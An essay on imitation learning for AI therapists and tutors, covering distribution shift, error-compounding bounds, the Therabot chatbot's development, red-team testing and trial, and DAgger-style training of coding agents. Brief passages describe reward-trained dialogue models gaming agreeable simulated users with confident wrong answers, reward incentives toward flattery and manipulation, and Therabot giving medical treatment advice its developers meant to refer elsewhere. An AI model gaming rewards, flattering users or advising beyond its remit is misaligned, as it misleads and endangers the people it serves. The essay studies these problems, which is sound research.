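# When AI imitates therapists and tutors: distribution shift, new users and the limits of personalization

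## What imitating a practitioner means and why new users strain it

In imitation learning, a developer collects examples of what an expert did in many situations and trains an AI model to do the same, so nobody has to write down what the expert was trying to achieve. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and video games. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn largely this way, by predicting the next piece of text that a person wrote.

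Therapists, crisis counselors and tutors do much of their work by talking, and transcripts can record what they say. An imitator is a model that learns from such transcripts to reproduce what the practitioner said. It may hold conversations on its own or draft replies for a human to send. The transcripts come from a limited set of practitioners and the people they met, and a new user may be older, poorer or sicker than anyone in them, or come from a different country. A good therapist adjusts to a new person, but it is much less clear that a model copying what the therapist said to other people will do the same.

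### Cloning a conversation

The simplest form of imitation is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's next move. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) formulates it for language models that act over many turns. The paper's models repair software, but nearly the same formulation applies to counseling. The state is everything the client and practitioner have said so far, and the label is the practitioner's next reply. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and training raises the probability of the one in the transcript.

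The usual measure is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual reply. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. The model is trained to minimize the total loss over all the recorded turns.

A therapy transcript of thirty exchanges yields thirty training examples. In the twelfth, the model is given the first eleven exchanges and the client's next message, and is trained to predict the therapist's reply. The therapist wrote all eleven earlier replies, so the model never trains on a conversation in which its own fourth reply fell flat and the client went quiet. A low loss therefore shows only that the model tends to say what the expert said when an expert also wrote the earlier replies.

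### Why copy at all

The main alternative is outcome optimization, in which the developer measures the effect on the user (a symptom score, a test mark, a thumbs-up) and trains the model to improve it. That sounds closer to what clients want, because people go to a therapist to get better and don't care whether the sentences resemble a therapist's.

One practical argument for imitation is that in many fields an expert can easily demonstrate a task for which nobody can write a good reward (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). Counseling seems to be such a field, because two supervisors can agree that a session went well and still struggle to name a number that would show it.

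The other argument is that rewarding a model for its effect on people reinforces whatever produces that effect, including manipulation. Flattery raises approval. A client who learns to play down symptoms on a questionnaire gets a better symptom score, and a student who gets the answer from the tutor gets a better homework mark. Behavior cloning doesn't create this incentive, because its loss doesn't depend on what happens to the client after the reply. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism on a small scale. Dialogue models trained by reward against simulated users that agreed too readily could collect the reward with confident wrong answers. A language model playing a user is easier to fool than most people, or at least can be fooled in different ways, so this result supports the mechanism more than it supports any forecast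 about real clients.

The protection is also limited because an imitator copies whatever persuasion its practitioners used, good or bad. And since training doesn't account for the consequences of replies, it doesn't correct an imitator whose replies leave a client worse off.

### When the conversation stops resembling the records

Distribution shift is a difference between the conversations a model was trained on and those it handles in use. When a model imitates practitioners, the shift has several sources, which call for different remedies.

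Client shift happens when a model's users differ from the clients whose sessions it learned from. Suppose a model learned from a university counseling service, where most clients were students worried about exams. When one of those students said "fine", the counselor usually moved on, and was right to. A 58-year-old widower who has stopped sleeping and answers "fine" to every question needs a different reply.

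The model itself causes policy-induced shift (a "policy" is a rule that maps situations to actions). In an example from Wang and colleagues, a math tutor model makes a small logical error on its first turn, and the student points it out or gets confused. The conversation no longer resembles the records, which hold only expert-guided sessions, and the model hasn't been trained to recover. It is prone to make another mistake, which moves the conversation further from the records. A model that matched the practitioner perfectly would never cause this kind of shift, but it could still face client shift on its first day.

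A change of medium alters what a reply means or what the practitioner could perceive. A tutor sitting beside a child points at the second line of a sum and asks, "What happened here?" The transcript records the question but not the pointing. If an AI imitating the tutor sends the same question through a phone app, with no page in view, the child has to guess what "here" refers to. Similarly, twenty seconds of silence is significant in a therapist's consulting room, but in a text chat the client may be doing something else.

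### How small departures add up

Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the damage from policy-induced shift. They study reinforcement learning (training by reward) on fixed transcripts, but their Theorem 3.1 holds for any two policies, including those of an imitator and the practitioner it copies.

Suppose a conversation lasts H turns, numbered from 0 to H − 1, and each turn earns a reward of at most R, under any chosen standard of a good turn. The derivation uses two quantities. The per-turn deviation εₜ measures how much the imitator's choice of reply at turn t differs from the practitioner's, averaged over the histories the practitioner would have produced. The history mismatch Δₜ measures how much the conversations the imitator has reached by turn t differ from the practitioner's.

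Wang and colleagues measure both by summing absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the more familiar total variation distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same inequality holds for total variation, and a deviation of 0.02 then means that the imitator and the practitioner would differ in about two replies out of a hundred.

Start with the cost of a single turn. The expected reward at turn t can differ between the two only as far as the combination of history and reply differs. That combination differs by at most the mismatch in histories plus the deviation in replies, so the turn costs at most

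R × (Δₜ + εₜ).

Next the client answers. The same client, faced with the same history and the same reply, responds in the same way whoever wrote the reply. The client's answer therefore cannot widen the gap, and

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ.

Both conversations begin with the same client, so Δ₀ = 0. Applying the inequality turn after turn gives Δₜ ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁, and turn t costs at most R times the sum of all deviations up to and including its own. It remains to add up the turns. The deviation at turn 0 enters the cost of all H turns, the deviation at turn 1 enters H − 1 of them, and the deviation at turn i enters H − i. Hence

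lost performance ≤ R × Σ (H − i) εᵢ, summed over i = 0, …, H − 1.

Early slips carry the most weight, since there is more conversation left for them to spoil.

In a conversation of 30 turns, with a deviation of 0.02 at each turn and a maximum reward of 1 a turn, the weights are 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465, so the ceiling on lost reward is 0.02 × 465 = 9.3 out of a possible 30. If each slip harmed only its own turn, the total would be 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. Doubling the conversation to 60 turns raises the ceiling to 36.6 out of 60, or 61%, even though the model is just as accurate at each turn. These are worst cases, in which the imitator earns nothing from the moment it departs from what the practitioner would do. In most conversations it would lose less.

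### A small group inside a good average

Developers usually report one accuracy figure for all users. Suppose the imitator deviates by 0.01 a turn with the 95% of clients whom the records cover well, and by 0.10 a turn with the 5% whom they cover badly. The average deviation is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0145, which is lower than in the previous example.

| Clients | Share | Deviation per turn | Ceiling on loss over 30 turns |
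|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered by the records | 95% | 0.01 | 4.65 |
| Badly covered | 5% | 0.10 | 46.5 |
| All clients, averaged | 100% | 0.0145 | 6.74 |

A client can lose at most 30 points, so a ceiling of 46.5 on the loss guarantees nothing to the badly covered clients. Measuring rewards directly might not expose the problem either. Even if these clients lost all 30 points, the average across all clients would fall by only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and a service that loses 1.5 points out of 30 against human therapists would probably consider that a success.

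The figure of 0.10 is also generous, because using it requires having measured the deviation for that group. The derivation relied on the two conversations sharing a client, both for the starting point and for how the client responds. The theorem still holds for a newcomer if we imagine the practitioner and the imitator each talking with that same person. But εₜ is then an average over the histories the practitioner would have had with the newcomer, and no such histories exist. The low loss on the old transcripts estimates an average over the practitioner's histories with past clients instead.

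### Where the square comes from

The sum of the weights, 30 + 29 + … + 1, grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Researchers in robotics and game playing knew about this growth long before anyone trained a model to imitate a therapist. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that supervised learning assumes training and test cases come from the same source, while an imitator's own actions determine which cases it meets next. They derived a bound on how much worse an imitator can perform than the expert it copies, which grows with the square of the task's length, and tested remedies on a racing game and a Mario game.

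Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a compact version of the result. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For 30 turns and an error rate of 0.02, the bound is 18, which is about twice the figure from Theorem 3.1 and grows in the same way.

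Ross and colleagues call this bound tight, meaning that on some problems the loss does grow quadratically. They cite an example in sequence prediction in which each output builds on the one before, and give a formula for the expected number of mistakes. With ε = 0.02 and 30 steps, the formula gives about 6.5 mistakes, compared with the 0.6 one would expect from the error rate alone. The number is higher because one mistake makes the outputs that follow wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it.

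Conversations between people rarely work like that, and Ross and colleagues have a way of expressing why. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the policy has error rate ε on the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to length so long as u stays small. In counseling u is often small. A therapist who sees that a remark has hurt can say so, apologize, and be back on course a few minutes later. The catch is in the other condition, the error rate on the imitator's own situations. To meet it, the imitator needs examples of repair, and transcripts of skilled sessions contain few clumsy moments to repair. (Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, an algorithm that has the expert label situations the model itself has reached, for this reason.)

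The direct evidence on how much language models compound their errors in practice comes from tasks far from therapy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total, turn by turn. They then planted wrong totals in the history at a chosen rate, as if the model had produced them. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. However, models that reason at length before they answer were unaffected. Nobody knows whether reasoning would protect a counselor model equally well against its own earlier misjudgment of a client, which, unlike a running total, it can't check with arithmetic.

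Real requests are vaguer, and the evidence on them is less settled. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports on simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance fell by 39% on average when the user revealed the request over several turns instead of all at once, and models that went wrong did not recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops but dispute the cause. They argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants, and that closing this gap in understanding significantly reduces the loss. If they are right, some of what looks like compounding error is a failure to understand the person, which would make it related to client shift.

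Newer models may not be immune. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without mistakes planted in the conversation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between the two was 0.52 with two planted mistakes by the assistant and 0.74 with one by the user. The model's success on a problem without planted mistakes thus only moderately predicted its success on the same problem with them.

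Wang and colleagues' own experiments support their theory only weakly. In math tutoring with simulated students, a model trained on conversations it generated itself reached 89.3% accuracy, against 85.0% for one trained on fixed histories. The 4.3-point gain is in the direction the theory predicts, but the standard deviation over three runs was 3.4 points. In document editing, the same change lowered the score from 33.8 to 26.1 until they trained the simulated user to behave more realistically. Both models also learned from rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of the histories but doesn't show how a pure imitator would have done.

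### The case that cloning is good enough

Foster and colleagues argue that the square is largely an artifact of earlier analyses of cloning. Those analyses start from the error rate per turn, whereas Foster and colleagues start from the share of whole conversations in which the imitator departs from the expert at any point.

Call that share ρ, and let R now stand for the most reward a whole conversation can earn. Suppose first that the expert is deterministic, always giving the same reply to the same history. A conversation with no departure loses nothing, and one with a departure loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R × ρ. The length of the conversation does not appear in this bound. ρ is also the same whether computed on the expert's conversations or the imitator's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's histories to the imitator's,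 which was the source of difficulty in the older analysis, therefore adds nothing to the bound.

The log loss then does the rest. Minimizing it over complete transcripts amounts to finding the model under which those transcripts were most probable, and standard statistical results limit how far such a model can be from the truth. With n recorded conversations, and Π the set of candidate models among which training chooses, Foster and colleagues obtain

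lost performance ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. More transcripts help, a larger set of candidates hurts, and H appears nowhere.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. An error rate of 0.02 per turn, with errors falling independently over 30 turns, affects about 45% of conversations, and the quadratic bound has to cover that case. Foster and colleagues instead limit the share of conversations that contain any error. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, where the cloned policy did about as well over long episodes as short ones. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, losses grew with length, which they attributed to the expert becoming more complicated to represent.

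The result rests on assumptions, and a therapist strains several of them before any new client arrives.

The set of candidate models must contain the expert. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same neural network architecture as the expert, which is impossible when the expert is a person. The assumption can fail, for example, when a practitioner draws on something absent from the transcript, such as a case file. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it fails, log loss can select a model whose error grows with length even if a good model is among the candidates. The paper also proves that no training objective that adds up losses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) can avoid this growth in general.

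The total reward must stay within a fixed range. This condition fits a session that is scored once, such as on whether a caller was safe at the end. If every turn can earn its own reward, R (the maximum total reward) equals H (the number of turns), and the upper bound grows in proportion to the session's length rather than to its square.

The model must use the same parameters at every turn, so that training on one recorded turn also improves its replies at the others. Language models meet this condition because one network produces all the replies.

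Human practitioners are not deterministic experts, because they do not always give the same reply to the same history. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. When every turn earns its own reward, the number of transcripts needed can again grow with the square of the conversation's length, unless no single reply can change the expected total reward by much when the expert carries on afterwards. When the whole conversation receives one bounded score, the guarantee remains independent of length, but the error shrinks more slowly as transcripts accumulate than with a deterministic expert.

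Finally, the demonstrations must come from the environment in which the imitator will work. In counseling, that environment is the clients, including who comes in, what they say first, and how they respond to what the counselor says. New clients directly violate this assumption. They don't change the shared parameters or the range of the reward. An expert who varies or whom the imitator can't represent is a problem with familiar clients too, although a new client may draw on skills that the recorded clients didn't need.

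More transcripts of the same kind do not help. Two models can give identical probabilities to every reply in every recorded history and differ only with clients who behave as no recorded client did. Their log loss is the same however many transcripts are used, so training cannot distinguish between them. But when the widower types "fine" for the sixth time, one model generates a question about what his nights are like, while the other generates "glad to hear it" and ends the session.

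## Therabot: a therapy chatbot trained on three kinds of conversation

Therabot is a smartphone app in which a language model holds therapy conversations by text. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist there, began building it in 2019. Their group trained it on three kinds of conversation, one after another. The first two led to what the researchers call "dramatic failures", according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025).

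Jacobson gave the fullest account on a podcast, Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025). His account is a developer's recollection, not a published experiment, and he paraphrases the early models' replies. But all three models were trained to imitate, and the group mainly changed whom each one imitated.

### Peers, then therapists

The group first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online forums where people with mental health problems talk to each other. It chose the forums because the data was easy to get and because studies, for example of cancer survivors, had linked taking part in such networks to better mental health. When Jacobson typed that he was feeling depressed and asked what he should do, the model replied, roughly, that it felt so depressed every day, had a hard time getting out of bed, and wanted its life to be over.

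The model had imitated its training data accurately. When someone on a forum describes being depressed, the next message often comes from another person who is depressed. "I feel like that too" can comfort a reader who knows that a fellow sufferer wrote it, but it is useless or worse from a chatbot acting as a therapist. The research concerned what people gain from belonging to a forum over time. Behavior cloning copies individual messages, and any given message may not provide that benefit.

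So the group trained a new model on thousands of psychotherapy training videos, which student therapists learn from. The videos show a therapist working with a consenting patient or an actor. When Jacobson asked the new model the same question, it replied "mm hmm". Within about five turns, it would often trace the user's problems to their mother, or to their parents more generally. On another podcast, Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), he said that nobody in the conversation had mentioned a mother. The team judged about one reply in ten to be good enough, meaning personalized and clinically appropriate.

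Sources differ on what this second data set was. Jacobson spoke of training videos in both interviews, while The Daily Beast's *The Strange, Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*, published before the trial, described psychotherapy transcripts. Both may refer to the same material, since a text model would need transcripts of the videos to learn from their dialogue. The distinction could still matter, because teaching videos are made to demonstrate technique and may therefore contain more bold interpretations and fewer dull stretches than ordinary sessions.

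### Why a nod fails in a chat window

The therapists in the videos were presumably good at their work, and students learn from the same recordings. Jacobson's explanation is that the data were wrong for the format. When a client is talking in a room with a therapist, "mm hmm" shows her that the therapist is listening and lets her go on. She also sees the therapist's face and posture and hears the tone of voice, and she may not even notice the "mm hmm" as a turn in the conversation. In a chat, the client has sent her message and is waiting for a reply, and "mm hmm" is all she gets.

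Behavior cloning cannot detect this difference, because it treats whatever the therapist said as the right answer, even if it was "mm hmm". The way a model picks its replies can also make it overuse such phrases. Suppose therapists in the recordings say "mm hmm" in 20% of their turns and use thousands of different sentences, each of them rare, in the other 80%. Then "mm hmm" is the most probable single reply in many situations. A model that always picks the most probable reply would produce it far more often than any therapist does, even if it had learned the probabilities perfectly.

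The next turn is an example of policy-induced shift. In Jacobson's retelling for Maximum Fun, the user insists on an answer, and the model replies "go on". Therapy clients seldom have to repeat a question because the therapist nodded instead of answering, so the videos would contain few examples of how to recover from that mistake.

The remarks about parents seem to be a different kind of failure. A therapist who connects a patient's troubles to her mother normally knows something about the mother, perhaps from an earlier session or the case notes. If that information is missing from the transcript, it is hidden context, and the model learns that therapists talk about mothers but not when they have reason to. Having the same therapist work by text chat wouldn't fix this.

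Other parts of expert practice also worked badly in a chatbot. Jacobson told Maximum Fun that a psychologist may interview a patient for three to six hours before starting treatment. People using the app found it unacceptable to answer question after question and get nothing back, so the team designed Therabot to start on the user's problem early.

### Writing the conversations from scratch

The group solved this by writing its own training data. Therapists in clinical trials follow manuals so that they all deliver the same treatment, and a manual typically assigns certain techniques to each session. In one session, the therapist might explain the disorder to the patient, and in another, help the patient plan activities that lift their mood. Team members went chapter by chapter through manuals for treatments that had succeeded in randomized trials. They picked out the techniques that would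 work by chat, which included most of cognitive behavioral therapy (a treatment that works on a patient's habits of thought and behavior). Then they invented a patient with a problem and a personality, and wrote both sides of a conversation. A second team member reviewed each dialogue before it went into training.

About a hundred people spent over 100,000 hours on the project, though it is debatable whether all of them count as experts. Jacobson calls the writers experts in one interview and lists postdocs, graduate students and undergraduates in the other. The trial's registration, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, credits research assistants. The writers' expertise came partly from the manuals and the second reader.

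Six months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the team judged about 90% of the model's replies to be what it would want. The Daily Beast gives the same figure and quotes Jacobson describing the other 10% as "weird" and lacking "human-ness".

The rise from 10% to 90% is hard to attribute to the data alone. The raters belonged to the team that wrote the examples, so a high score partly means that the model had learned the team's style. Language models also improved a great deal between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson insists that the problem was the data, not the models, and the "mm hmm" story supports him, but the interviews don't describe a test that compared the same model trained on the videos and on the written dialogues.

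Even if 90% of replies are good, about 96% of conversations with thirty replies will contain at least one bad one, assuming bad replies occur independently. How much this matters depends largely on whether the bad replies are merely odd or harmful.

The written dialogues solved the problem of the medium, because the writers composed every reply to be read on a screen. They also removed one source of hidden context, since whoever wrote the therapist's lines had no tone of voice or facial expression to go on. But they may have reintroduced another, because someone who invents a patient knows what is wrong with her and can easily write a therapist who guesses right too soon. The clients were also imaginary. A team at one American college had to think up the people who would later use Therabot, and anyone it didn't think of was missing from the data, just as the widower was missing from the student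 counseling service's records.

### Looking for bad replies

The team spent the next two years on risk. They chatted with the model and tried to get it to endorse things that would make a person's mental health worse. In one test, they told it they wanted to lose weight. Jacobson said on the Pushkin podcast that almost any general-purpose model will try to help, and that earlier versions of Therabot did too, which could be dangerous for a user with an eating disorder who is already underweight. In another test, they discussed the ethics of suicide as a person in great suffering might. They wanted the model to avoid encouraging suicidal thoughts and to offer some actual help.

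Whenever the team found a bad reply, it added training data for that situation, and it continued until it found no more gaps. This resembles expert relabeling, the step in DAgger where an expert supplies the right reply at a point the model itself has reached. Both methods focus experts' time on situations the model handles badly, which is more useful than having clinicians write more dialogues on topics it already handles well.

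This process only partly resembles DAgger, in which the model's ordinary behavior determines which situations come up, including dull ones that nobody would think to test. Staff members steered the conversation toward dangers they had already imagined, so when they stopped finding gaps, it showed that they had run out of successful attacks. That is weaker evidence than a low error rate with real users.

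### The trial

The team then tested Therabot in a randomized controlled trial and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The trial enrolled 210 adults from across the United States who had major depressive disorder or generalized anxiety disorder, or who were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For the first four weeks, the app prompted users daily to start a conversation. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but got no prompts. Both groups filled in symptom questionnaires after four and eight weeks.

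Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives these average changes among the people who had Therabot:

| Group | Measure | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | Depressive symptoms | 51% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | Anxiety symptoms | 31% |
| High risk of an eating disorder | Concerns about body image and weight | 19% |

These percentages compare users with their own starting point. Depression often eases over two months anyway, especially in people who signed up for a study when they were feeling bad, so the comparison with the waiting list is better evidence of Therabot's effect. Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

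About 95% of people with access to the app used it. On average, they each sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours in conversation. They rated their working alliance with it, a standard measure of how much client and therapist trust each other and agree on goals, about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

For the first half of the trial, Jacobson and his colleagues read every message to and from the app, usually within an hour. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so there was about one correction for every 2,000. This suggests that gross errors were rare, but it doesn't show how often replies were merely unsuited to the person, because staff would not have contacted a participant to correct a dull suggestion.

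The corrections dealt largely with medical advice, a problem that two years of probing had missed. A significant number of users described medical symptoms to Therabot. Some thought they had a sexually transmitted disease, described it in detail and asked how to treat it. The team wanted the app to refer these users to a doctor, but it assessed their symptoms and recommended treatment. Jacobson told Pushkin that the advice was "fairly reasonable", but staff contacted all of these users and recommended that they see a physician.

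A manual for cognitive behavioral therapy wouldn't prepare a model for that request, so the knowledge probably came from somewhere else. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the versions in the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two general-purpose language models with openly available weights. The team had fine-tuned them, meaning it trained the existing models further on new examples. (Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team trained its own model "from scratch", which conflicts with Jacobson's account unless Heinz meant the data set or a later version.) A general model has already been trained on plenty of medical text. When a user asks about something the experts' dialogues don't cover, fine-tuning hasn't clearly taught the model how to respond, and it can fall back on what it learned before.

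The mistake also shows that a shift in clients can come from how people see the service. Someone who would never mention an embarrassing infection to a psychotherapist may well mention it to an app that is available at 3 a.m. and that, Jacobson suspects, people don't expect to judge them. The people in the trial had the conditions the team had trained Therabot to treat, but they still brought it problems that nobody had written into the training dialogues.

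### Which clients, and compared with what

According to its registration, the trial excluded people who were in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. This was a sensible precaution in a first trial, but a wrong reply could do the most harm to people like these, and some of them would use a public app. Recruitment through online advertising also favored people who own a smartphone and are willing to try a chatbot. Participants ranged in age from 18 to the upper sixties, with a mean of 33.9 according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. The average result could be good even if the few oldest participants did poorly, because a small group has little effect on an average.

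It is harder to tell whether Therabot's replies fitted the individual. The app does adapt, in that each reply depends on the conversation so far. Jacobson told Hepburn that it is meant to match the technique to the problem, so that a user who avoids social situations out of fear gets help with approaching them in small steps. He also hopes it can treat connected problems together, such as anxiety and drinking in someone who drinks to get through parties, whereas older apps had a separate module for each. But the trial compared having Therabot with not having it, so we can't tell from the results whether a version that gave everyone the same sound advice would have reduced symptoms as much. When Jacobson spoke to Maximum Fun in May 2025, the team had not yet analyzed whether the benefit differed by age or other characteristics. He expected many people would not benefit and would do better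 with a human.

The waiting-list comparison is also a problem because participants knew whether they were getting Therabot or waiting for it. Any difference between the groups therefore includes the effects of hope, daily attention and knowing that researchers were reading the conversations. People on the waiting list could seek treatment elsewhere, as Jacobson pointed out in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), so the control group wasn't necessarily untreated. But the trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist.

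Some coverage claimed more than this design can support. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* reported that a properly trained bot can be as effective as human clinicians, or more so. Jacobson himself claims that the improvement was about as large as in other trials of good outpatient therapy. Those trials had different patients and often different control groups, so similar results don't establish that the treatments are equally good. Jacobson believes that Therabot is probably not inferior to human therapists, and said in 2025 that he wanted to test this in a direct comparison.

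A general chatbot told to act as a therapist would be a more informative control for the question of imitation. If it did equally well, the 100,000 hours of work on the dialogues would have added little beyond safety, though safety may be reason enough to do that work. Other groups have run trials with active comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessment alone. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared a GPT-3.5 chatbot that followed a detailed therapy prompt with human-delivered online treatment for young adults. Neither trial tested Therabot, and Jacobson warns against applying one chatbot's results to another.

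### New populations and a new goal

The team has tried to serve unfamiliar clients by adapting Therabot to one population after another. One version, Therabot-CALM, is for people with cannabis use disorder who also have anxiety or depression. FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression* lists a four-week trial of this version with 15 planned participants and no control group. A trial like this can show whether people will use the app, but not whether it works. Jacobson was also planning a version for young adults. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* described several trials in different clinical settings as finishing or about to start. By then Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring the app into use, but in August it was still available only within research studies.

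Heinz told Valley News that month that the team never optimizes Therabot for "engagement for the sake of engagement", and that it is "optimized toward measures of human wellbeing". He was probably describing the team's goal, although the second phrase literally means that training maximizes measures of wellbeing. In the method Jacobson has described, experts write replies that they believe will help, the model learns to reproduce them, and the researchers measure symptoms afterwards. The team could use outcomes in training by selecting conversations according to how clients fared, but neither man has described it doing so.

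He also said that the team has never used participants' conversations for training. That would require consent from every participant, and removing names would not be enough to hide their identities. The policy protects people who confided in the app at their worst moments, and it keeps their approval and symptom scores from shaping its replies through those conversations. But it also limits how the team can correct a model that learns by imitation. When Therabot advised a user on treating an infection, staff could correct the advice, and the team could write a new dialogue about a similar case. The team could not have an expert write the right reply at the point where the real conversation went wrong and train the model on that.

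## Coding agents: expert correction on the model's own attempts

Researchers who build coding agents can have an expert correct the model at the point where it went wrong, thousands of times, which Therabot's developers could not do with users' conversations. A coding agent is a language model that repairs software by reading files, editing them and running commands over dozens of turns. Its mistakes affect only a disposable copy of the program, a stronger model can act as the expert at any hour, and automated tests show whether the repair worked. Counseling and tutoring have none of these advantages, so software is the cleanest place to test whether expert correction helps a language model over many turns.

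### How DAgger works

DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues tried out on video games, repeats a loop:

1. The developer runs a mixture of expert and learner. At each turn the expert acts with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β. In the first round β is usually 1, so the expert does everything.
2. At every point the run reaches, the expert supplies the action they would take there, even if the learner's action is the one that takes effect.
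3. The developer adds these pairs of history and expert action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. The developer retrains the learner on the whole collection, just as in behavior cloning.
5. The developer lowers β and starts again.

In DAgger, the expert supplies all the labels while the learner generates more and more of the histories. In a kart-racing game where a person supplied the steering, behavior cloning stopped improving as the person drove more laps, because good laps look alike and contain few recoveries. After 15 one-lap rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a player trained by behavior cloning often got stuck when it ended up pressed against one. The DAgger player got into the same position during training, received labels for it and eventually learned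 to get out.

For DAgger to guarantee that the learner's extra error grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square, the expert's average share of the turns must shrink toward zero over the rounds. The expert must also be able to recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, and at least one candidate model must match the expert well on the situations collected over the rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, stresses that the improved bounds depend on assumptions like these.

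### Finishing the attempt or grading every word

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show why this is dangerous with the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy, so a learner that drives off the cliff immediately can agree with the expert nearly all the time. The counseling equivalent might be a client who has stopped answering. Almost any supervisor would write some version of "are you still there?", so a model that drives clients into silence could match its supervisors well.

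Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the learner begin, interrupts it at a random moment, tries an action and has the expert finish. The developer scores how well the rest of the attempt went and trains the learner to choose actions that lead to good scores. This teaches it to avoid the cliff. In therapy, however, the score would have to measure how clients fared, so this would be outcome optimization. The expert's skill can also mislead the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert driver who safely takes a narrow cliff road, which therefore scores well even though no available learner could manage it. A blunt challenge to a client could score equally well if a gifted therapist always handled what came next.

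In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the whole attempt, and the teacher states how probable it finds each possible next token along the way. Training moves the learner's probabilities toward the teacher's. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which at each point is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

p × ln(p / q),

where p is the learner's probability for the token and q is the teacher's. A token to which the learner gives 0.3 and the teacher 0.01 adds about 1.0. In the opposite case, in which the teacher favors a token that the learner has almost dropped, the token barely changes the sum. The learner is therefore pushed to settle on one of the teacher's good options, as *A Brief Overview* (2026), an introduction to the method, explains.

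A therapist can write a better reply but can't give a probability for every token in a model's vocabulary. For teachers who supply only text, *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) lists corrections, critiques and preferences as substitutes for these probabilities. Correcting a conversation produced by the model being trained is a form of expert relabeling.

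### Two tests on software

Li and colleagues compared these methods on two small learners, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. They trained the learners on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, such as bug reports, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. Thirty-four of the test tasks would not run on their system, which left 466.

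| Training method | Solved by 4B learner | Solved by 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning of the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixture at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

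The DAgger-style method beat the strongest baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points with the smaller learner (18 more repairs) and 3.6 points with the larger (17 more). With 466 tasks, sampling error is about two points on each score, so I wouldn't rely much on either gain alone. But the method also came first at both sizes on 100 tasks held back from SWE-Gym. The reinforcement learning baseline is a weaker comparison because it used only 293 training tasks.

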